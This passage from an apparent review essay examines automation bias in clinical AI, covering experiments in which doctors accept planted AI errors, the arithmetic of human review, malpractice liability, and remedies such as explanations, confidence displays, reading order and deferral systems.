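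Jabbour and colleagues also tested explanations, which regulators had recommended as a way for users to catch a model's mistakes. Half the clinicians saw, with each prediction, an image meant to show which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 without, a difference that chance could easily account for (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). A modest benefit is still possible. But a highlighted patch of lung shows only which area influenced the model, and that doesn't help clinicians judge the prediction if they can't tell whether the patch is pneumonia or fluid.

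The participants in these two studies had no choice about seeing the advice. Qazi and colleagues made it optional in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They recruited 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wanted. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained no errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors in three of the six. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, they intended the errors to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

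Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on a doctor who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points, because that figure includes doctors who didn't consult ChatGPT and averages over all six cases, three of which had sound recommendations in both groups. If those three recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. If doctors who didn't consult ChatGPT also lost nothing, the difference was about 40 points for those who did. Some of this difference came from losing good advice rather than from being misled, because the comparison group had error-free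 recommendations instead of working without ChatGPT.

A larger trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy for automation bias on 72 doctors. It used recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw a rating of each recommendation's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. The researchers introduced the errors, so the trial doesn't show how often ChatGPT-5.1 makes mistakes on its own. The result suggests that some doctors without the ratings had the knowledge to do better but didn't use it, though the ratings also gave the other group extra information.

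### Whether experience protects

A smaller study of brain scans supports the pattern that Dratsch and colleagues found, and it includes readings without AI, which theirs lacked. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers judged 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the false mark. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

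| Study | Participants | Bad advice in | Compared with | Difference with bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 mammograms | Correct advice | Inexperienced −60 points, moderately experienced −57, very experienced −37 |
| Aneurysm study | 9 readers | 10 of 20 scans | No advice | Inexperienced −40 points, moderately experienced −13, very experienced 0 |
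| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | 3 of 6 cases | No advice | −11 points |
| Qazi trial | 44 doctors | 3 of 6 cases | Correct advice | −14 points, averaged over all six cases |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. Two of the studies compare bad advice with good advice, which makes the difference larger than a comparison with no advice would. The studies also measure different outcomes: an exact rating, a judgement that a scan is normal, the likelihood of three diseases, and a score for reasoning. In the aneurysm study, a reader who moved from "unremarkable" to slightly suspicious counted as affected, even if she wouldn't have acted on the change. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with residents, counted an answer as biased only if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. Lyell and Coiera found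 similar inconsistency in the older research, where few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

In both imaging studies, the least experienced readers were the most affected. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, the inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings, which would make them more likely to defer to the AI. The studies differ on how much experience protected readers. Very experienced radiologists were clearly affected in the mammography study, while very experienced readers in the aneurysm study didn't change at all. But the aneurysm study had only three readers at each level, so its result may reflect those three people more than their experience.

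Trainees have good reason to defer to the system more than consultants do, because it is right more often when trainees disagree with it than when consultants do, as the Singapore mammograms showed. But trainees are also the least able to recognise when they shouldn't defer. A trainee who follows a good system closely may do better on average and still accept nearly all of its mistakes.

Goddard and colleagues found conflicting evidence on how experience affects clinicians' reliance on technology, according to a summary in PSQH. Clinicians rely on technology less as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but growing familiarity with the technology can lead them to doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information. None of the four experiments in the table followed people through years of using a tool. A radiologist with 20 years of practice might resist an unfamiliar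 product's errors in an afternoon's test, but resist them less after reading 30,000 mammograms with it.

### From the experiment to the ward

The advice in these experiments was wrong in 30% to 50% of cases, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool with that error rate. Clinicians' average accuracy would be much higher with a tool that made fewer errors. Based on the figures from Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly if 30% of suggestions were wrong, but about 77% if 5% were wrong.

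However, radiologists would probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, and this calculation assumes the share would stay the same. A radiologist who hasn't seen an odd suggestion for a month may be less suspicious than a participant who sees several in an hour. If she caught none of the errors, her average accuracy would fall only from 77% to 76%, so a hospital that monitored average accuracy would hardly notice that she had stopped checking.

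The mix of cases is also artificial. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested how radiologists respond to AI and to a high rate of cancer, using a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found cancer in roughly six women out of 1,000. Radiologists will presumably look harder when they expect cancer in half the women than when they expect it rarely.

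It is less clear which way the absence of real patients distorts the results. A participant who accepts a wrong answer harms nobody, so she may put in less effort than she would at work. She also can't examine the patient, call a colleague or repeat a test the next morning, which give a doctor on the ward more chances to find a mistake. But the UCSF nurse went ahead even though she had doubts and the patient was in front of her. Real work also involves interruptions, night shifts and habits formed over years. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had more than 12 minutes for each case, more than many doctors get.

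These experiments also do not show that the tools do harm on balance. Researchers who leave the errors out often find an improvement. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), for example, chatbot use was associated with more accurate diagnoses among 185 medical students. Such a result provides little evidence about automation bias because it depends on how often the chatbot was right.

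Evidence from ordinary care is scarce and easy to misread. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did little better than guessing. They call this "compelling evidence" that specialists did not directly adopt its output, but the evidence is weaker than that. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly sensible, they would resemble what the specialists would have written anyway, so copying would not show up in the notes. The result makes a large change in the specialists' decisions unlikely, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

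A more useful study starts with the system's real errors and counts how many the clinicians accepted. *Black Box Warning* cites one on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity that machines have interpreted for decades. The machines had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or thin the blood in a tenth. Blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and these patients did not need them.

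A quarter is far below the share of errors that radiologists accepted in the mammography experiment. It may also underestimate the share that doctors would accept from newer tools, because doctors learn to read electrocardiograms as students and many know that the machine's interpretation is unreliable. A doctor can also check a tracing for atrial fibrillation in under a minute, but has no equally quick way to check a chatbot's two-page assessment of a patient with five diseases.

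## Whether a supervising clinician makes AI safer

The usual safeguard against AI errors is a human in the loop, a clinician who must review or approve the output before it takes effect. John Whyte of the American Medical Association told Axios that for now "physicians have to be in the loop". This makes patients safer only if the reviewer catches a good share of the system's errors and adds few of her own. The experiments on automation bias cast doubt on whether reviewers catch enough errors. The errors they add matter just as much, because doctors also reject a good deal of correct advice.

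### What review removes and what it adds

If the reviewer never changes a correct answer, the calculation is short:

errors reaching patients = system's error rate × (1 − share caught)

A more accurate system can leave patients worse off if the doctor catches fewer of its errors. In the earlier example, the system was wrong in 10% of cases and the doctor caught 80% of its errors, so 2.0% of patients got a wrong answer. If a replacement were wrong in 3% of cases but she caught only 20% of its errors, 2.4% of patients would get a wrong answer. She would have to catch a third of the new system's errors to keep patients as safe as before.

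As in the test of Emanuel's argument, a real reviewer also spoils a share *f* of the correct answers. With *e* for the system's error rate and *c* for the share of errors caught, the total is

errors reaching patients = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The table adds a 2% rate of spoiled answers to the same invented example.

| Per 1,000 cases | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes | 100 | 30 |
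| Errors the doctor catches | 80 | 6 |
| Errors she misses | 20 | 24 |
| Correct answers she spoils | 18 | 19 |
| Wrong answers with review | 38 | 43 |
| Wrong answers without review | 100 | 30 |

The supervising clinician removes so many of the older system's errors that her habit of overriding it does little harm by comparison, but with the newer system she does more harm than good.

### Good advice that doctors don't use

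In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; first version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gained nothing on average from a good AI. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also had the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, or both.

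The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal reader who combined its estimates perfectly with a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to them. But their accuracy didn't improve on average, because the gains and losses cancelled out. They did better when the AI gave a confident estimate that a disease was absent, and worse when its estimate was uncertain.

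Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. One was that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is an 80% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the AI's output should cut those odds by a factor of eight, the new odds are 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. If she gives the evidence half its proper weight (on the researchers' logarithmic scale), she cuts the odds by a factor of only 2.8 and ends up at 59%, still thinking that the patient probably has pneumonia.

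Giving the AI's opinion too little weight can't by itself make a radiologist worse off than having no AI, because she still moves in the right direction. But the radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, which can make them worse off, because both opinions came partly from the same X-ray. A shadow that misled the radiologist may have misled the AI too, and if she takes its agreement as separate confirmation, she counts the same evidence twice.

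The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, most patients should get a diagnosis from either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, depending on how confident the AI is. Few should get one from a radiologist who has seen the AI's estimate. The experiment is limited in that its reference standard was the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, its main results cover two broad types of abnormality, and its AI was an image classifier from 2019. But distrust doesn't seem to explain the result. The radiologists had seen the AI's accuracy figures and 50 examples of its output beforehand, and only 16% of those who answered a survey at the end thought it was inaccurate. Telling doctors that a tool is accurate may therefore do little to help them use it properly.

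Doctors have similarly failed to make full use of a chatbot's ability. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 did not diagnose written cases significantly better than doctors who couldn't, although GPT-4 did better than both groups when the researchers gave it the cases directly. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is an older model.

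Results from real visits are harder to interpret. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. Patients first answered about 25 questions in a chat. An AI made by the company K Health then suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a doctor saw the patient by video. Experienced physicians later rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' final decisions optimal in 67.1%.

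The published ratings supply the numbers for the formula if "inadequate" and "potentially harmful" both count as errors. The AI made about 14 errors per 100 visits, and the doctor's decision was acceptable in about 8 of those. In about 15 of the other 86 visits, the AI's recommendation was acceptable but the doctor's decision wasn't. At face value, the doctors caught 60% of the AI's errors but went wrong in about 18% of the cases it got right, so errors rose from 14 to 21 per 100 visits.

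Several weaknesses in the study limit what these figures show. The doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's advice, and nobody knows how many did. Doctors who never saw the advice can't have rejected it, so the study is closer to a comparison of doctors with AI than to a test of supervision. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the rating process. The raters also defined optimal care partly as following guidelines, which probably favours software with built-in guideline-based rules.

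The visits were also easy, mostly for coughs, sore throats and urinary symptoms. Even so, Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that in more than one case in five, the AI's confidence was too low for it to give recommendations. Zeltzer and colleagues left those patients out of the comparison, but a clinic would still need someone to treat them.

A high override rate doesn't by itself show that doctors rely too little on AI alerts. In the sepsis example at the start, 95 of the 135 alerts were false, so a doctor with perfect judgement would have dismissed 70% of them. The Kenyan trial, in which clinical officers often departed from sound advice, is better evidence of under-reliance because experts judged both the advice and the response.

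### When a doctor and an AI together beat the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on combining people with AI. It pools 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results in Hedges' *g*, the number of standard deviations between two average scores.

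People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever partner was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which partner that was:

- When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people alone.
- When the AI was better than the people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54, though it was still well ahead of the people alone.

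One set of experiments in the review illustrates the difference. People were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. People were right 81% of the time when identifying birds in pictures, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong, which would fit the pattern, but they didn't test this.

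Results with newer chatbots are broadly similar. The same team's continually updated review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the team checked only small samples, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The second comparison also uses fewer than a tenth of the results. Still, almost none of these studies were in the earlier review, so errors are unlikely to explain why both reviews found the same pattern.

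A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone or the better of the two partners, according to Medical Economics. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* gives figures from what appears to be the same review. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it, but fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

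Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think such results are too pessimistic. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in those conditions, with a *g* of 0.12 relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, compared with −0.17 where participants got no feedback. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the experiments also differed in other ways.

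A doctor who approves a diagnosis and never learns what happened to the patient is in the same position as the participants who received no feedback. The more pessimistic figure could therefore be more realistic for much of medicine, even though Berger and colleagues may well be right about what people could achieve.

### How far this counts against oversight

The JAMA article cites the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues to support its claim that a doctor's review will make a superior AI worse. The meta-analysis supports a narrow version of that claim. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. If an AI is clearly better than doctors at a task, and both have the same information, letting the doctor make the final decision will probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

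These findings are far from showing that oversight makes care worse. The results varied enormously between experiments, and tasks involving birds and hotel reviews are a poor guide to work on a hospital ward. The comparison with AI alone is also hypothetical for most clinics, since rules on payment, regulation and liability largely assume that a clinician is involved. If the choice is between a doctor with AI and a doctor without it, the same evidence favours using the AI.

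Almost all of this research also scores answers instead of following patients. Ranji calls for comparisons in ordinary care that measure clinical outcomes, patients' experience and unintended harm. Without such comparisons, neither the benefit nor the harm of a doctor's review has been proven. Zeltzer and colleagues, for example, had no follow-up data, so they can't say whether patients did worse when their doctors departed from the AI's advice.

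Average accuracy can also mislead because it counts all errors equally, though some matter far more than others. An AI might make 30 errors in 1,000 cases, three of them dangerous. A doctor might catch two of the dangerous ones, miss the other 28 errors and add ten trivial ones of her own. The total would rise from 30 to 38, but dangerous errors would fall from three to one, so most patients would prefer her to be there. There is little sign of such a benefit in the virtual clinic. About 13 of the AI's 461 recommendations were potentially harmful, and in about eight of those visits the doctor's decision was potentially harmful too. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

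Doctors also have information that the AI lacks. In the radiology experiment, the clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, and the AI had only the X-ray. At the virtual clinic, doctors did better than the AI when the patient's story changed between the chat and the video call. They also corrected some diagnoses after looking at the patient, for instance when one had thrush in the mouth. Part of this advantage may disappear, because software could take in photographs and records, but a person still has to do physical examinations such as pressing on a tender abdomen.

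Without a doctor, patients also have to supply the facts themselves. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that Whyte cites a February 2026 study in Nature in which most patients couldn't communicate effectively with language models. An AI that outperforms doctors on a tidy case might do worse than them when a frightened patient has to describe the problem.

Treatment also depends on what the patient wants. A correct diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat doesn't settle whether an 88-year-old woman who keeps falling should take a blood thinner, or whether she is willing to. According to TecnoAndroid, Wachter concedes that human involvement sometimes makes the result worse, but he values doctors who can deliver a grave prognosis or help a patient choose. He compares doctors to the doormen of expensive apartment buildings, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they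 also take in parcels and listen to complaints.

This is a good reason to keep the doctor, but a weaker reason to let her overrule the diagnosis. She can discuss the blood thinner without rereading the electrocardiogram. The American Medical Association states in its own framework that the objective is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today", as quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

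Clinicians can supervise an AI without approving every answer. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that is only a correlation. A medical example is UpDoc, software for adults with type 2 diabetes that the FDA cleared in 2025. According to Hindustan Times, clinicians set the targets and limits, and UpDoc gives the patient insulin doses within them. It can also withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. This arrangement uses the doctor's knowledge of the patient at the start and doesn't rely on her to spot one wrong dose among hundreds of right ones.

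### Who carries the blame for the rare error

Most clinical AI still requires a doctor to sign off on each result. Suppose a hospital's AI reads 5,000 scans a year and gets 25 of them wrong. The doctor who approves its reports catches 15 of those errors, a respectable rate, and the other ten go out under her name. One of those ten patients has a tumour that the report missed, and sues. A malpractice case generally turns on whether the doctor took the care that a reasonable doctor would have taken. The patient's lawyer shows the jury the scan and asks why she signed the report. The jurors already know that the scan shows a tumour, and they don't see the 4,975 scans that the AI read correctly.

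This is the kind of lawsuit behind Mello's question about 20 correct answers in a row. In Wachter's account in Health Populi, the doctor is "the one who's holding the bag" when the system fails.

She deserves some of the blame, because checking is her job and 20 correct answers prove little. If she had seen 2,000 correct answers, her trust would be much more reasonable, but the same record would make her attention more likely to slip. The better the system's record, the harder it is for anyone to do the checking that the law holds her responsible for. The hospital chose the software and decided how many scans she must approve in an hour, and the vendor's software made the error. If she alone is liable, neither the hospital nor the vendor has much financial reason to find out how many errors reviewers catch.

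Fear of a lawsuit could also make the supervising clinician a worse reviewer. She may order a needless scan or reject sound advice so that nobody can accuse her of following a machine, which increases the share of the AI's correct answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Overriding the AI doesn't protect her either, because if it was right, there will be a record that she dismissed its warning. It is hard to say how strongly such fears affect doctors' decisions, but a rule that punishes only the reviewer gives her reasons both to defer to the AI too often and to override it too often.

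A fairer arrangement would hold the doctor responsible only for what a reviewer can realistically do in the time available, and hold the hospital and the vendor responsible for the rest. To set that standard, a hospital would need to slip known errors into the ordinary workload and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch one in five, the doctor's signature gives patients little protection and mainly determines whom they sue.

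## Displays, workflows and training meant to correct reliance

A hospital that finds its reviewers catch one in five planted errors can try to help them catch more. Most proposed remedies change what the screen shows or when the doctor sees the AI's answer, and some train doctors in the tool's weaknesses. But a remedy may just make doctors more sceptical, so that they reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

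Schemmer and colleagues' two rates can show whether a remedy makes doctors better at telling good advice from bad or only harder to persuade. Suppose doctors switch to the AI's answer in 80% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and keep their own answer in 50% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. The two rates add up to 130%. If a remedy changes them to 70% and 60%, the total is the same and the doctors have only become harder to persuade. If it changes them to 80% and 60%, the total rises to 140% and the doctors have become better at telling good advice from bad.

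If doctors become equally less likely to accept correct and incorrect advice, they make fewer errors only if the AI is wrong in more than half of its disagreements with them. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right in 71% of disagreements, so more scepticism of this kind would have made the dermatologists less accurate. Experiments in which a third or half of the advice is wrong therefore make scepticism look more useful than it would be with a tool accurate enough for a hospital to keep.

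### Explanations, highlighted regions and links

Explanations are meant to let doctors see when the AI has reasoned badly. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians, 13 of which measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. In two studies explanations made clinicians accept more correct advice, and in three they did more harm when the AI was wrong. One study found both effects, which suggests that its explanations mainly made the advice more persuasive. The highlighted X-rays in Jabbour and colleagues' study, described earlier, made no clear difference.

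The averages can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Unaided, they were off by 23.5 days on average. With the AI's estimate, the average error fell to 15.7 days. When the software also showed similar images from its training data, with heatmaps marking the matching parts, the error was 14.3 days, though this further improvement could be due to chance.

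One participant's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants relied on the AI when it was closer to the truth and ignored it when it wasn't only slightly more often with explanations (69.2%, up from 65.8%), and this difference could again be due to chance. The study was small, and sonographers don't normally judge fetal age by eye. Still, nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't easily offer explanations only to the people they help.

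Explanations probably work best when they make an answer quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem unaided. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an interview study of radiologists judging how far a cancer had spread, is consistent with this. Explanations that marked individual lesions let the radiologists catch errors about those lesions, but not errors in how the AI derived a stage from them. The radiologists most trusted a different type of explanation, which resembled clinical reasoning. A vendor that chose the explanations doctors trust most could therefore miss the ones that best expose some errors.

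Links to sources should follow the same rule. A link lets a doctor quickly check a drug's usual dose, so it should help them tell a wrong dose from a right one. It helps much less with Wachter's 82-year-old who has a clot, an old bleed and failing kidneys, because a guideline the AI quotes correctly may still not fit the patient. Links may also reassure a doctor who opens none of them. This is an argument, not a trial result, but a hospital could test it by planting answers whose citations don't support them.

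### Displayed confidence

A confidence score could show doctors which answers to doubt, which explanations mostly haven't done. This works only if the score is lower when the AI is wrong, and the calibration studies showed that for many models it isn't. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested displayed certainty with clinicians. In one, displaying it improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI's certainty was high, possibly because they stopped checking.

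The way a screen presents an AI's confidence can also affect reliance. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of dogs with an AI that gave a confidence for each possible finding and added a red triangle at 60% and above. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked a finding as present in 20% of judgements when the AI's confidence was 55% to 59%, and in 48% when it was 60% to 65%. A few points of confidence can't justify such a jump. The radiologists seem to have treated the triangle as a verdict that the finding was present.

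In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models from different families. Using other models is sensible because models are poor at identifying their own mistakes. As described earlier, the doctors who saw the ratings did better (95% confidence interval for the gain, 1.4 to 13.9 percentage points).

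However, the researchers had planted the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make them too. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may well make the same one, in which case the light would be green. The published result also pools the cases with good advice and those with bad advice. Since half the recommendations were seriously wrong, doctors who had only become warier of all of them might also have scored higher.

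### Who reads first

An obvious way to guard against anchoring is for clinicians to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Doraiswamy and Benioff report in Time that a Duke University team recommended this order after testing an FDA-cleared brain-scan tool that often raised false alarms. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, 11 of the radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, while eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing the output and could then revise it.

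The table compares both orders for a hypothetical reading session, using the accuracy that Fogliato and colleagues measured on findings that experts seldom dispute. The session has 30 X-rays with 33 possible findings each, which require about 1,000 yes-or-no judgements. Suppose the AI gets 50 of them wrong.

| | AI first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | About 95 minutes | About 95 minutes |
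| AI errors caught | 31 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| AI errors repeated | 19 | 17 |
| Mistakes where the AI was right | 38 | 57 |
| Total wrong judgements | 57 | 74 |

Reading first catches two more of the AI's errors but adds 19 mistakes on findings that the AI had right. It lowers the reader's error rate by four percentage points when the AI is wrong and raises it by two points when the AI is right. If *e* is the AI's error rate, reading first therefore reduces the total only when

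4*e* > 2(1 − *e*)

which means that the AI has to be wrong more than a third of the time. With so few radiologists, chance could account for differences of this size, so the table is better as an illustration than as a forecast. It also counts all mistakes equally, and a hospital might accept 19 trivial ones to catch two dangerous ones.

The equal reading times surprised the researchers, who had expected the extra step to slow people down. The researchers suggest that readers who saw the AI's output first may have considered it more carefully. But the fastest reader averaged about one minute per image and the slowest over six, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

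The radiologists who answered first then mostly ignored the AI, changing 70 of 10,560 judgements and only 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. In this experiment, reading first mainly lowered reliance on all advice. The order mattered least for findings that needed immediate care, where a mistake would be most serious. When the AI flagged such a finding, radiologists marked it as present 67% of the time if they saw the AI's answer first and 65% if they read first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

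Doctors revised their answers more readily in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which compared its analysis with theirs, listed the disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources alone, 82% when they consulted the AI afterwards, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The overall difference between the two orders could have been due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

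After a second opinion from the AI, scores for those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The doctors clearly did not just stick to their first answers, and a list of disagreements may prompt them to revise more effectively than a flag alone. But the AI was good at these cases and its advice contained no planted errors, so the trial doesn't show whether either order protects against bad advice. Part of the gain could also have come from considering the case a second time.

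Going first took the doctors 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that chance could explain. When the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. Over 20 such cases, going first would add 19 to 31 minutes to a doctor's day.

A less obvious drawback of having the clinician go first is that the AI can anchor on her opinion. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when she went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A doctor who takes that overlap as confirmation is partly relying on her own opinion repeated back to her. Anchoring can make the AI's recommendations better or worse, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates. The software described in that paper asks the clinician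 whether she wants to share her assessment before the analysis starts. If she declines, she gets an independent analysis and can add her own view afterwards, which seems the better default.

Even if reading a case before seeing the AI's output doesn't make doctors more accurate, a hospital may want them to do it for a sample of cases, to measure their reliance on the AI and give them some practice working unaided.

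### Prompts that force a second look

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a person who is about to accept an answer by habit. Medicine used these before AI, for example the "diagnostic time-out" and the rule that a doctor must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong over-relied on it less often than people who got explanations. But they liked the system less, and Fogliato and colleagues note that such prompts also take time.

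The results don't always carry over to clinical judgements. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk that psychiatric patients will become violent, in which three forcing prompts failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the prompts most.

A prompt that asks only why the AI might be wrong also pushes doctors towards rejecting its advice. They can respond by rejecting more good advice as well as bad, so a fall in over-reliance doesn't show better judgement. A fairer prompt would ask the doctor what finding would settle the disagreement, and then to look for it. The prompt would have to appear rarely, or doctors would click through it as the UCSF staff did with their alerts.

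### Systems that stay silent or hand the case over

A system that withholds doubtful answers doesn't require the doctor to spot the bad ones. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues described in 2023, learns from past cases when to use the AI's reading and when to pass the case to a clinician. Researchers usually evaluate such systems by combining stored answers from doctors and AI. This method assumes that a doctor who receives a case from the AI will decide it just as she would have without AI.

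*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure, the same condition as in the team's earlier study. Acute respiratory failure can have more than one cause at once, and for each possible cause the screen showed either the AI's prediction or the message "the model defers to you".

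When the AI was wrong, showing its predictions cut treatment accuracy from 62% to 50%. Hiding those predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who were told that a prediction had been withheld more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment than clinicians working without AI, especially if they had never used AI at work. They had all ticked a box confirming that the absence of a prediction didn't mean the AI had found the patient to be well. Some may still have taken it as a weak sign that nothing was wrong, though the experiment doesn't establish why they held back. In this illness, undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment.

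The test also favored the software because the researchers used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will show some wrong ones, and doctors may trust those more because the system didn't hide them. Handing cases over to the doctor can still be the best of these remedies where the AI's confidence predicts its errors well. It spares doctors some bad advice without making them doubt good advice, but the hospital has to count missed treatments separately instead of relying on average accuracy.

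### Training in a tool's failures

General courses on AI have a poor record so far. The doctors in the Qazi trial had all taken one, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, teaching clinicians about AI didn't change their trust in it, and knowing more about AI either made no difference to performance or was associated with worse performance.

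Training in one tool's known failures is more promising in principle, because it gives the doctor a reason to doubt some answers and not others. A doctor who knows that the fracture software often misses the scaphoid can press on the base of the thumb whenever a patient has fallen on a hand, and still trust the software as much as before on forearm fractures. That would be discernment in Schemmer and colleagues' sense. But the training can cover only failures that somebody has already found, and a software update can immediately make it wrong.

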